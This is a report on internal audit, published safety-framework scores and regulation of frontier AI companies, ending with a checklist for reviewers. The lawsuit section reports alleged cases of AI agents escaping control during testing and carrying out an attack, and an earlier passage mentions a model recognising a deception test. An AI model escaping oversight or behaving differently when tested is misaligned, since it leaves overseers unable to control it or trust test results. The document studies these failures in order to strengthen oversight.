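Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these companies should adopt the model's internal audit function, which evaluates whether a company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and usually reports to the board's audit committee. It could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate idea of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could have taken their concern to such a function when the executives dismissed it.

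Schuett also described three limitations. Audits add friction, for example when evaluators have to find old records in the week before a release. Senior managers can capture the auditors, perhaps by influencing their budget or steering them away from awkward subjects. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. An auditor trained in finance might confirm that somebody signed off a deception test without realising that the model had recognised the test. The board can reduce the last two problems by setting the head auditor's pay and paying for specialists.

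*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through four choices a company would have to make.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but it costs the most, delays releases the most and produces findings that go out of date fastest. Audits of systems such as access controls and incident response stay valid longer and rely mostly on ordinary security skills. Audits of decision-making cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest.

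Most frontier companies already have evaluators and outside assessors testing their models, so internal auditors should probably start with systems and decisions. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, an auditor could have listed every channel and tested each one with a request that the classifier should block. Doing this every quarter would have limited the gap to about three months, instead of eleven.

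A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the last arrangement, because the company can give staff and outsiders different levels of access and still gain some credibility from outside involvement. A company with ten safety staff can't afford an audit department, but its board could hire an auditor for a few weeks a year.

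A company's structure can be audited once a year, continuously, or at some frequency in between. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. A company might review its committees once a year but have software check every hour that its safeguards are switched on.

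A company could give auditors organization charts and policies, internal reports, incident records and interviews, or technical material such as code and logs. More access improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak. Incident records and interviews are especially useful for checking whether a structure works, because policies show only what the company intended.

Auditors can check a random sample of a company's gate decisions instead of reading all of them. If one in twenty decisions lacks a required approval, an auditor who examines 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such decision (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

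### Scoring the published frameworks

Outsiders usually have to start with a company's published safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 percent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

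Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent.

Governance had the largest gap between the typical framework and the best available commitments. The median score was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best commitments would score 75 percent. These low scores are hard to excuse because boards, risk officers and auditors existed long before frontier AI.

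Only Microsoft clearly named the owners of its risks, by delegating authority to particular executives. It scored 75 percent on that criterion, while nine of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this person owned the risks or oversaw the people who did.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, for placing its framework under the company's general internal audit. Outside review was more common. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly every year, but the reviewer would only have to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they improved safety.

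OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent on board oversight, while nine companies scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, but also lets management decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

The scores have some weaknesses. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. They acknowledge that other people might score the same passage differently, but they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

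### What a framework cannot show

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good habits will score badly if its document is short. Excellent promises will score well even if the company breaks them. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scores also don't reflect how well a company would carry out its promises, so it could get full marks for setting danger thresholds even if it set them too high to be useful.

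OpenAI's score of 90 percent for board oversight is weak evidence that the oversight works. The framework gives the board a power, but the public can't see how often the board has used it or how much its members knew when they didn't use it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's own board, so they have to put the mission first while answering to investors. The website is written by campaigners, and overlapping boards don't prove that directors ignored a danger. Minutes of a meeting where the safety committee questioned a release would be much better evidence.

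Comparing old and new versions of a framework is one of the few checks that anyone can do. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. A company can have good reasons for such changes, but readers can't judge those reasons unless the company gives them.

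### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the three lines. Signing it is voluntary but can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to define who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about severe risks. According to Gomez and colleagues, the results of that assurance must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose who does the work. It could therefore comply without an internal audit department.

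California's SB 53 relies more on publicity. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise only to "consider" an audit is hard to break.

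In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Scott Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The report adds that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. OpenAI has asked the governor to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

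California's lawmakers have also proposed rules for auditors. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers. Such rules could help because a company that chooses its own auditor can pick one with too little expertise or independence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 take an approach similar to SB 53's. A company operating in all three states will therefore have good reason to make sure its staff follow its published framework.

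Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Those assessors mostly study particular models, tests and training runs, but an auditor of the company's controls would also have to examine how the company makes decisions.

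### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office already had some influence over the company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), the office said it had won concessions over OpenAI's restructuring to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

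The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while telling the public that its safeguards were strong.

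According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other companies have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that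 OpenAI broke its own policies.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order to change how the company works. That order would probably matter more than the penalties.

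Bonta's office and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. The office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will keep doing so. If the case goes ahead, the state may get internal records showing who approved the July test and who was supposed to monitor it, which a well-run company could give its own board within a day.

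### Ten questions for a reviewer

For each question, a reviewer should ask the company to produce a document or point to an actual event, because almost any manager can describe a good process. Board members can demand everything in the table below. Outsiders can answer some of the questions from public incident reports, old versions of a framework, and assessors' notes about what they could not see.

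If a company has made only a few releases, the absence of safety delays doesn't show much. Suppose a competent safety team would find a good reason to delay one release in ten. The company would still have about a 35 percent chance of making ten releases without a delay. Over thirty releases, the chance falls to about 4 percent, and the reviewer should start to wonder whether the team can delay anything.

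| Question | What would answer it | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did a specialist team last delay a release or a training run? | The team's objection, the decision and the original date | Every delay was one that the research leaders wanted too |
| When did a manager last overrule such a team? | The manager's written reasons, and a record of what happened next | Nobody wrote down a reason |
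| Who owns each serious risk, and who oversees it? | A list of names, and a conversation with each person on it | One person does both, or someone didn't know they were on the list |
| What happened to the last person who raised a serious objection? | The written reply and the person's next pay review | The person whose deadline was at risk decided their pay |
| Are the safeguards running everywhere? | A test request sent through every channel, including contractors' platforms | Nobody has a complete list of channels |
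| Which dangerous cases would get past every check? | Results from planted cases that someone ran through each check separately | Each team has only its own catch rate |
| What did the last big training change do to the monitoring? | A signed record with measurements from before and after | The monitoring team heard about the change afterwards |
| How did the company discover its last serious incident? | A timeline from the model's first harmful action to the halt and the report to the board | An outsider noticed first |
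| What have auditors and assessors been unable to see? | A log of refused requests and redactions, with the assessors' comments | The company alone decides what the public learns about the refusals |
| Which safety promises has the company changed in the past year? | The old and new frameworks, with a reason for each change | "Will" has become "may", without an explanation |
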